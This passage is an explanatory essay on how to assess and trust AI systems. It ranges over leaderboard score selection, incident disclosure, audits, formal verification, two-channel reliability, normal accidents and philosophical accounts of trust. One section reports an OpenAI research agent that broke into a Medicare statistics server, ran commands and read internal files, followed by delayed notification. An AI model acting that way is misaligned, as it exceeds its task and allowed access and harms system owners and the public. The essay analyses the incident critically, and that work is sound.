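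Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the difference was noise, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With uncertainty as large as in this experiment, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Later votes should correct this, as Arena says, but by then a high ranking on release day may already have attracted customers and press coverage.

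When the versions differ, choosing the highest scorer can also yield a better model, which Arena considers a benefit. But a version that Arena's users like may be no better at other work. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the study to argue that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models handle long, consequential tasks.

Arena says its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test several. Singh and colleagues reply that only some companies knew they could do this. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own rankings. Neither side's evidence establishes that companies lied about their scores. But as the programmer Simon Willison argues, Arena's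 first reply missed the main point. The unpublished scores would show how many attempts a company needed.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent by having it research spending on medicines in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then turned to a statistics website run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the website's server, and it read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

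Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in Australia's parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
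| 11 September | Government staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for the first part of this period. It found the incident during a review it started after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company then took at least 29 days to notify the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". The government's handling added another two weeks before the announcement.

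Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable, and his government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. His deputy described the impact as relatively minor. None of the published documents shows that OpenAI gave false information. The company disclosed a breach that Australia's security agencies had missed, which is some evidence of candour. Some checking was reasonable, but a brief warning in August wouldn't have prevented that checking.

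Delayed disclosure distorts a safety record even if the company never lies. Someone who checked OpenAI's public record on 1 September would have found no sign of a breach that was then more than ten weeks old. If incidents commonly take three months to become public, a clean record for the past three months is very weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

### Audits and incident reports

An outside audit can add an independent factor to the calculation, but only if the auditor collects evidence that the developer can't filter. Auditors of the dosing program would need dose records straight from the pumps. Auditors also need to be free to report bad news. The Justice Department chose Volkswagen's compliance monitor from candidates the company proposed, and Volkswagen couldn't hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards. Boeing's 2025 deal was weaker because it let the company choose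 its own compliance consultant, who therefore has more reason to please Boeing.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could drop its auditor when the findings became embarrassing. A clean audit under the accord therefore deserves less weight than one from an auditor the company can't dismiss.

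Mandatory incident reports lower q in a different way, by making silence an offence. Prosecutors could charge Cruise over an omission without proving that its cars were unsafe on average. But Cruise already had a duty to report, and that duty alone did not prevent the omission. The prospect of large fines does not always deter concealment either, since people who expect nobody to find out may discount even an enormous penalty. Volkswagen employees gave a supervisor a presentation on the possible fines in April 2014, and the company kept hiding the software for more than a year.

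The definition of a reportable incident also matters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that harmed nobody probably falls outside it. The deadline also runs from discovery, so it doesn't shorten the weeks before the developer notices.

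For benchmarks, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and allowing each company at most three private versions at a time. In the pass-or-fail example, reporting the best of three attempts instead of 27 lowers the chance that a bad model passes from 75% to 14%. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model is good by up to 7. Arena planned a milder change. It would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

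### Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and can see its tests as they happen. They could notice discarded scores, or an incident the company was slow to report, which an auditor reading only the final report would miss. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These are promises by the companies under evaluation, and how far they lower q depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to inspect and publish their findings without permission. Evaluators who spend months among the developer's staff may also come to share its assumptions and become less independent.

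Whistleblower protection lowers q by making it harder to keep a secret that many people know. Suppose 20 employees know about hidden failures and each has an independent 5% chance of telling a regulator. The probability that nobody tells is then 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That would reduce a q of 0.05 to about 0.018 and raise the limit on a clean report from 20 to 56. If protection from dismissal doubles each employee's chance of telling to 10%, the probability that nobody tells falls to 12% and the limit rises to about 164.

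Employees' decisions to speak up are not really independent, because colleagues share the same managers and fears. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their supervisors several times from 2006 onwards, yet the software stayed secret for years. The company's plea papers record that an employee told California's regulators about it in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions. By then the regulators had the road measurements and had been asking increasingly specific questions for more than a year.

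## Whether any design can be free of faults

Volkswagen's cars passed the official test because their software recognised the test. A mathematical proof about a program is harder to cheat, because it covers every input, tested or not. In formal verification, engineers describe in a formal language what a program must do and prove that its code does so. A separate program checks every step of the proof. The hospital could run that check itself, without trusting the maker.

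### What a proof can be about

People who call a system "proven safe" may mean that the program matches its specification, that the specification is right, or that the whole system of people and machines will not fail. Mathematics alone can settle only the first claim, because the program and the specification are both formal texts.

Suppose the specification for the dosing program sets the dose at 0.1 milligrams times the number in the weight field. A proof could show that the program always calculates this correctly. If a nurse enters the weight of a 70-kilogram patient in pounds, as 154, the program will order 15.4 milligrams instead of 7, and the proof will still be valid. The designers could add units to the specification, and they could then prove the program correct only once it converted pounds to kilograms. But somebody has to think of the units first, and a nurse can still enter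 another patient's weight.

Engineers can prove, for example, that a specification never allows a dose above 10 milligrams an hour, but whether 10 milligrams is the right limit is a medical question. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate these two issues in their templates for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under these templates, proving that an autonomous system meets its requirements counts towards safety only if a further argument shows that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

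### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory. In 2009 researchers in Australia published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do nothing that its specification doesn't allow.

The researchers worked with an abstract specification of the kernel, a more detailed executable version, and the C code. They proved that the executable version permits a matching step for every step the C code can take, and that the abstract specification does the same for the executable version. Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are statements that stay true through every kernel operation. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or enter an endless loop, even if a malicious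 program is running on it.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found 144 more. The kernel had seen only light use by then, so this isn't a fair comparison between proof and long use as ways of finding bugs.

The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new tools and research, and the group thinks it could repeat the work in under 10. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The group has also compared its costs with those of conventional certification, but has put the conventional cost at $1,000 per line in one place and $10,000 in another. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that engineers still disagree about whether proofs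 are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, made no mistakes. The researchers later removed this assumption for some processors by extending the proofs to the compiled code. The developers list the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The hardware works as the formal model describes.
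- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, programs can learn about each other only through the channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false for real processors. The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, extract secrets from small differences in timing. The attacks don't refute the proof, but a user who thought it covered all leaks would have been wrong. With the list, a reviewer knows where to look, and checking a few assumptions and about 1,500 lines of code is much less work than checking the whole kernel.

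### Testing a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the proof ensures that properties established for a program's source code also hold for the compiled code. The proof took 50,000 lines in the proof language Coq and four person-years, according to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). The guarantee doesn't apply to programs whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, such as those that read past the end of a list.

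In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe testing compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if code from two compilers gives different results, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

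Csmith at first found wrong-code errors in CompCert too, but they came from parts that the proof didn't cover. It found no errors in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, though it had found them there in every other compiler. By early 2011, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version after six years of processor time, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

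Ordinary compilers improved too. One of Csmith's developers later ran a million random programs through a newer CompCert and found no errors, while GCC, a widely used compiler without a proof, made one. In another million, GCC, CompCert and a third compiler, Clang, all made none. By the zero-failure rule, that second run supports the claim that each compiler mistranslates at most about three in a million programs of the kind Csmith generates. The test gives little information about how GCC handles other kinds of program, while CompCert's proof still applies to them.

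### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Distributed systems run on several computers that must keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with lost and duplicated messages.

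| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A server without protection against repeated requests still passes verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | After an internal crash, the tool approves any program, however wrong |

The developers confirmed all the problems that Fonseca and colleagues reported, but IronFleet's didn't accept that the gap about repeated requests was a bug. They held that the correctness property they had proved didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. No proof could settle this, because the dispute was over what the system should do.

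The search lasted more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers reach agreement. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 known bugs in four distributed systems without proofs. Of these, 58 were in communication, recovery, logging or protocols, which the prototypes also handle, and 12 of those 58 were in protocols. If protocol bugs made up the same share of bugs in the verified systems, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the 11 bugs in their running code was a protocol bug. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the proofs worked, but the evidence is stronger because the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs.

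IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and none of the 11 connection bugs, which suggests that extending a proof to cover more components helps. Ordinary testing also helps. The researchers' tests of the boundary between verified and unverified code detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that safe AI is impossible in principle, often citing results about what computers can't decide. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

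The same reasoning shows that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it would ever order an overdose. Suppose one could. Take any program Q that has no access to a pump, and write a new program that runs Q and, if Q stops, orders an overdose. The new program orders an overdose exactly when Q stops. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

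This rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. If the last line of the dosing program replaces any dose above 10 milligrams with 10, and nothing else can reach the pump, it's easy to prove that the program never orders more than 10. A checker can also return "don't know". A hospital that installed only programs with a proof of safety would reject some safe ones, but it wouldn't have to solve Turing's problem.

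Real computers have finite memories, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. In theory, a checker could go through every state of the machine. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this isn't practical.

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues use an argument like the one about overdoses to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would harm people. The proof is sound, but the title overstates the result. Developers need to contain only the program they built, rather than every possible program, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. Gabriel de Melo and colleagues made a similar reply in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), proposing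 that AI systems be built from components with proven properties, in an architecture that guarantees the system will stop.

That reply assumes that someone can define acceptable behaviour formally and build a useful system from proven parts. Nobody has done this for a general-purpose AI system, because large neural networks are hard to analyse and "harm" is hard to define. Rice's theorem gives no indication of how long these obstacles will last.

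The impossibility argument is stronger when applied to the whole system of people and machines, because nobody can prove that hardware will never break or that an operator will never make a mistake. But nobody can prove this for bridges or aircraft either, and a system without such a proof could have a one in ten chance of disaster or a one in a billion chance.

### A channel that may be perfect

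A proof that a system has no faults can support an estimate of the probability that it has none, even if the proof might be wrong. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim convincingly that it has no faults, so it was required to have a probability of failure on demand of at most one in a thousand. The second is much simpler and is wired in hardware. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) grew out of the problem of assessing Sizewell's protection, which one of the two researchers had worked on.

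Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p(A) be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p(B) the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p(A) × p(B)

Two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplication is valid here because whether B has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once p(A) and p(B) are known, A's failure on a hard demand therefore gives no information about whether B has a fault. To stay this simple, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which a faulty B fails whenever A does.

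Suppose the dosing program orders an overdose once in 10,000 doses, and a simple limiter blocks any dose above a maximum for the patient's weight. If the limiter has a 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that an overdose reaches a patient is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million, per dose. At 2,000 doses a day, that is an average of at most 0.73 overdoses a year, compared with 73 without the limiter. That average combines a 99% chance that the limiter stops every overdose with a 1% chance that it lets through as many as 73 a year.

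Both channels might also share a mistake, for instance if the program and the limiter both receive a weight in pounds. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, which gives an approximate upper limit of

C + p(A) × p(B)

In one example, C is 10⁻⁵, p(A) is 10⁻³ and p(B) is 10⁻², so the total, C + p(A)p(B), is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels until p(A) and p(B) were 10⁻⁴, the product p(A)p(B) would fall a thousandfold, but the total would fall only by about half. British assessors commonly refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, because they always have some doubt about its basic requirements.

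### Where the second number comes from

Testers can estimate p(A) by running A on realistic demands and counting failures. They can't estimate p(B) this way, because a single channel is either perfect or not. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same task, and taking p(B) as the share that contain a fault. In practice, assessors have to judge p(B) from the channel's simplicity, its proof, and a test record without failures. One failure would disprove the claim of perfection, and the makers would have to replace the channel.

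"Perfect" here means never failing dangerously, so p(B) must include the chance that a valid proof rests on a wrong specification. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the method to systems that must always meet deadlines. They list four ways a claim of perfection could be wrong: the hardware model may be inaccurate, the theory may be flawed, the analysis tool may have bugs, or engineers may use the tool incorrectly.

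The theory failed in one of Burns and Littlewood's examples. In 1994 researchers published a supposed proof about message delays on the CAN bus, a network that connects a car's electronic parts. Manufacturers used it to check the systems of at least 20 million cars before other researchers found a flaw in 2007. Burns and Littlewood add that the flaw would not have led to missed deadlines, because the systems had enough time to spare. They consider it reasonable to assume a chance of less than one in a thousand that a simple, well-tested channel is imperfect.

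The probability that a design contains a fault is a judgement, and there is little data to test it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. All three verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had at least one bug in their code, specification or tools. But those were research prototypes of at least 20,000 lines each, and a dose limiter might need only a few dozen. The comparison mainly shows that a proof alone doesn't justify a figure like one in a thousand, and that the case for such a figure must rest largely on the design's simplicity.

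Assessors who can't settle on single values can use a rule that Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo summarised as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p(A) is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p(B) is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the joint failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, which leaves a doubt of up to 15%, far larger than the failure probability being claimed.

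Absolute perfection may also be unnecessary. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider a channel that is "quasi-perfect", meaning it may fail, but so rarely that it is perfect for practical purposes. Quasi-perfection is easier to believe of a real device than perfection, and it adds only that tiny failure probability to the limit.

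A second channel also adds its own false alarms. Either of Sizewell's systems can shut the reactor down unnecessarily, and a faulty limiter could block a dose that a patient urgently needs.

### Normal accidents

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby describe how this happened. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in control. It calculated the right commands but had a fault that kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored this alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

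The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents like this are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. The A340's fuel system was complex in his sense, but it was loosely coupled enough for the crew to divert and land.

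Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this pessimism. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a well-run nuclear plant all did dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, people who checked each other's work, rewards for reporting mistakes, and a willingness to let whoever had the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Such places became known as high-reliability organisations.

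The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of American nuclear weapons. That history seemed a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear war or explosion, so Sagan looked for near misses.

*The Limits of Safety*, by Scott Sagan, describes many failures in the systems that controlled US nuclear weapons, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, now thought to have been a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was there to watch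 the base's early-warning radar and confirm whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the base and a weapon had exploded, a flight meant to guard against false warnings would have caused one.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the military often failed to learn from these incidents, partly because units that reported them risked blame. This is good evidence that discipline and backup systems had not removed the danger, but weaker evidence that an accident was inevitable, because every incident was stopped in time, as research on high-reliability organisations would predict.

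The theories are hard to test because neither predicts a rate. A system with no accidents doesn't refute Perrow, since an accident may still be to come. Organisations tend to earn the label "high-reliability" through a good record, and may lose it after a disaster. Dulac, Marais and Leveson add that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, for instance by keeping aircraft far apart. If so, its record shows that designers can choose looser coupling, not that good organisation can make a tightly coupled system safe. The hospital could loosen the coupling by having the pump wait ten minutes before starting any non-urgent dose, so that a nurse has time to stop it.

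### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to give advanced AI systems the kind of assurance that seL4 has. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

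An AI system could write a dosing program together with a proof that the dose never exceeds the safe maximum, so the verifier wouldn't need to analyse the system's neural network. The hospital would run a small, trusted checker and reject any program whose proof failed, so it wouldn't matter whether the AI system was honest or how it had found the proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding work on this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

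The main objection, which Andrew Dickson makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody can build a world model that represents a human body or a society precisely enough for strong guarantees. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody has. For the dosing program, it is realistic to prove what the pump delivers, but proving that no patient will be harmed would require a model of how each patient reacts to the drug.

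Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It could include every reaction that doctors consider possible, and the dose would have to be safe in all of them. The system could also compare its observations with the model and switch to a safe backup when they disagree. This works well when a safe backup exists, such as stopping the pump, but less well when the patient depends on a continuous infusion. The proof would still not cover any reaction that the model leaves out, so the guarantee has the same weakness as a risk calculation that omits a cause.

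Proofs about neural networks have so far covered small or simple cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. Even such proofs can have gaps. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker could fool verified networks because the verifiers ignored the rounding errors of real computers.

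Progress on proofs about ordinary programs has been much faster. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet, but on only 27% in Lean, a language also popular with mathematicians. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these tasks were far smaller than an operating-system kernel, but if the trend continues, proofs like seL4's could take much less work.

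If proofs became easy to produce, the quality of specifications would matter more. A model that writes both the program and its specification could pass the checker with a specification that requires too little, much as IronFleet's checker passed a server without protection against repeated requests. A pharmacist can read and correct a one-line rule about the maximum dose, but an agent that runs a ward would need a specification covering everything it must not do to patients, staff and records. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a guarantee of that kind for a general-purpose agent.

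## What trust requires beyond a low failure rate

Without such a guarantee, a hospital that lets a program set doses relies on an expectation that could prove wrong. A well-supported failure rate can make this reliance reasonable. But many philosophers think trust requires something more, and they disagree about whether a machine can provide it.

### Disappointment and betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, he might have disappointed them but wouldn't have betrayed them, because they relied on his routine, not on any concern for them. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. People who trust someone give that person a chance to harm them and are confident that the person won't take it.

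People can rely on others they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned food in the only local shop, customers may have to keep buying there. They no longer trust the people around them, but they can rely on a poisoner's fear of the new security guards. A hospital can similarly rely on the fear of fines felt by the maker of an autonomous system, but only while the maker expects to get caught.

Baier adds that trusting someone usually involves giving them some discretion, within limits that most people understand without being told. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple oversteps those limits, even with kind intentions. OpenAI's agent overstepped its task when it broke into the Medicare portal while researching spending on medicines. If its report had then been accurate, the run would have counted as a success under a failure rate based only on accuracy.

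### What the further element might be

Trust involves more than relying on someone's goodwill. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) cites the philosopher Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster, who relies on the victim's goodwill but doesn't trust the victim. Holton holds that trust requires a "participant stance", which means treating the other party as a person who is answerable for letting people down, and being ready to feel betrayed.

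Karen Jones proposed in 1996 that when people trust someone, they expect her to be moved to act by the thought that they are counting on her. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows a case to show how trust differs from reliance. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can rely on him while the penalties last, but the fact that they are counting on him does not influence what he does.

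Katherine Hawley rejected motives as the test for trust and proposed commitment instead. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers but would have no right to feel betrayed if there were none one day, because nobody had committed to providing them.

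Suppose the maker of the dosing program signs a contract to report every fault within a day, and keeps to it only to avoid a lawsuit. On Baier's account the hospital relies on the maker without trusting it, but on Hawley's account the hospital can trust the maker, because the commitment exists whatever the motive. Hawley's account seems easier to apply to companies, since a hospital can read a contract but can't easily find out whether a company wishes it well.

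Ferrario doubts that any single account of trust will cover every case. A small child trusts a parent without weighing evidence, while colleagues may trust each other's competence with little interest in motives.

### Whether people can trust a machine

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would say we can trust robots or institutions only if that trust shares important features with trust between people. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti et al., 2023) sets out the usual argument against trusting AI. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill, or accepts moral obligations, and AI systems do none of these things. On this view they can't be untrustworthy either, because neither word applies to them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the European Union's guidelines for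 trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

Ryan reaches the same conclusion by dividing trust into parts. A passenger in a driverless car can be confident that it will arrive, believe that it drives competently, and be vulnerable if it fails. But the car can't betray the passenger, and it lacks the right kind of motive. The passenger is therefore only predicting how the car will perform, which Ryan calls reliance. He follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in arguing that trust can't simply be prediction. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they may still differ about whether to trust that person. People also make peace treaties with enemies who broke earlier promises. A defender of the prediction view could reply that such enemies may have new reasons to keep their word, and that treaties often provide for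 inspections.

Some philosophers argue that machines have a little agency. Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI systems to a Berlin key, which its owner can remove only by locking the door. The key contributes to a social purpose, so they count it as an agent in a minimal sense. But a key can't be held responsible when something goes wrong, and Durán and Pozzi question whether such minimal agency can support the expectations that come with trust.

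Zanotti and colleagues avoid this problem by treating trust in AI and trust between people as related but separate concepts. They would use "trustworthy AI" to mean a system that people have designed and used in an ethically acceptable way. This makes the phrase meaningful, but readers who know the ordinary sense of "trust" may still think the system itself cares about them.

Ryan also objects on practical grounds that calling an AI system trustworthy lets its makers shift responsibility onto it. This is a reasonable worry about advertising, but changing the word may not achieve much. Laws and contracts probably matter more, and a company that calls its program "reliable" can still blame the program when something goes wrong.

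### Believing a system nobody can explain

Even if people can only rely on AI rather than trust it, they need good reasons to do so. Transparency, meaning insight into how a system produces its results, might provide them. But Durán and Pozzi point out that large neural networks are too complicated to follow step by step, so researchers often use a second program to explain the first. The researchers then need a reason to believe the second program's explanation, which could require a third program.

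Computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop, does not require insight into a system's inner workings. It holds that a belief is better justified if it comes from a process that usually gives good results. Evidence that a system does so comes from its technical performance, its basis in established science, and scrutiny by other experts. For example, an AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and BenevolentAI's team advised caution for those patients. The researchers did not need to examine the neural network to debate this risk.

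This theory's standard of success is too low for high-stakes tasks, because a process counts as reliable if it gives scientifically valuable results more often than not. A dosing program that was right 99% of the time would pass easily, yet at 2,000 doses a day it would make 20 errors a day. Durán and Pozzi accept that a single missed cancer raises the question of whether doctors may keep relying on a system that still counts as reliable. They also warn that when only a few kinds of evidence are available, each can have too much influence. Their claim that the kinds of evidence are independent may be too optimistic, because tests, textbooks and reviewers can all miss the same problem.

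A related dispute is whether a good record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Sam Baron holds that it can if the inductive evidence is sound, while Fan holds that an opaque system is not a proper object of trust. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

Opacity alone seems a weak reason to refuse to rely on a system, since patients rely on doctors whose brains they can't inspect. But an explanation can show whether a system's past accuracy is likely to hold in new cases. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that reportedly could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Critics suspected that it had mostly learned to detect smiles, which were more common in the pictures of non-criminals. If they were right, its record would be a poor guide to its accuracy on any other set of photographs,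 and an explanation might have revealed this before anyone used it.

A system's good record also doesn't oblige anyone to accept every result. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust*, imagine a program that recognises wolves and makes errors about as often as its users expect. When it labels a Siberian husky a wolf, a dog trainer can reject that answer because it conflicts with what she already knows, and still trust the program in general. A pharmacist can do the same when a system recommends a dose ten times the usual size. But if her knowledge is out of date, she may reject correct doses.

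### Trust as less checking

Ferrario finds it "somewhat disheartening" that philosophers are still debating reliance and trust in AI. He proposes starting with reliance, which nobody disputes, and treating trust as one of its properties. On his account, the less people monitor a system they appropriately rely on, the more they trust it. Trust defined this way doesn't require goodwill, and researchers can measure it in experiments.

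If a pharmacist needs 30 seconds to check a dose, checking the hospital's 2,000 daily doses takes almost 17 hours a day, or about 6,100 hours a year. Suppose she catches 90% of the program's errors. If the program is wrong once in a thousand doses, her checks prevent about 660 wrong doses a year. If it is wrong once in a million, they prevent about two in three years. Dropping the checks would be efficient only at the lower error rate.

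*Data over dialogue* (2025) rejects an earlier version of this idea, in which trust meant relying on a medical AI system without updating one's beliefs about it. The paper objects that Ferrario and his co-authors gave no reason for redefining the difference between trust and reliance in terms of monitoring. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should involve constant monitoring at all. People cross bridges every day without inspecting them, and this looks like ordinary reliance.

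This criticism only partly applies to Ferrario's newer version, because he no longer treats trust and reliance as opposites. But his version measures something quite different from what Baier described. The safety driver in Tempe did very little monitoring, so by this measure she trusted the car a great deal, even though her reliance on it was inappropriate. The measure doesn't show whether Uber deserved the driver's trust or Elaine Herzberg's.

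### Trust in the people behind the machine

Margit Sutrop argues that talk of trusting AI is really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Philip Nickel similarly holds that a doctor who lets a program settle a question gives it some of her own authority and expects it to work as it should. The developers are obliged to make sure it does, and she trusts them "through" the program. Ryan makes the same distinction about the auction site eBay, where users rely on the software and trust the company.

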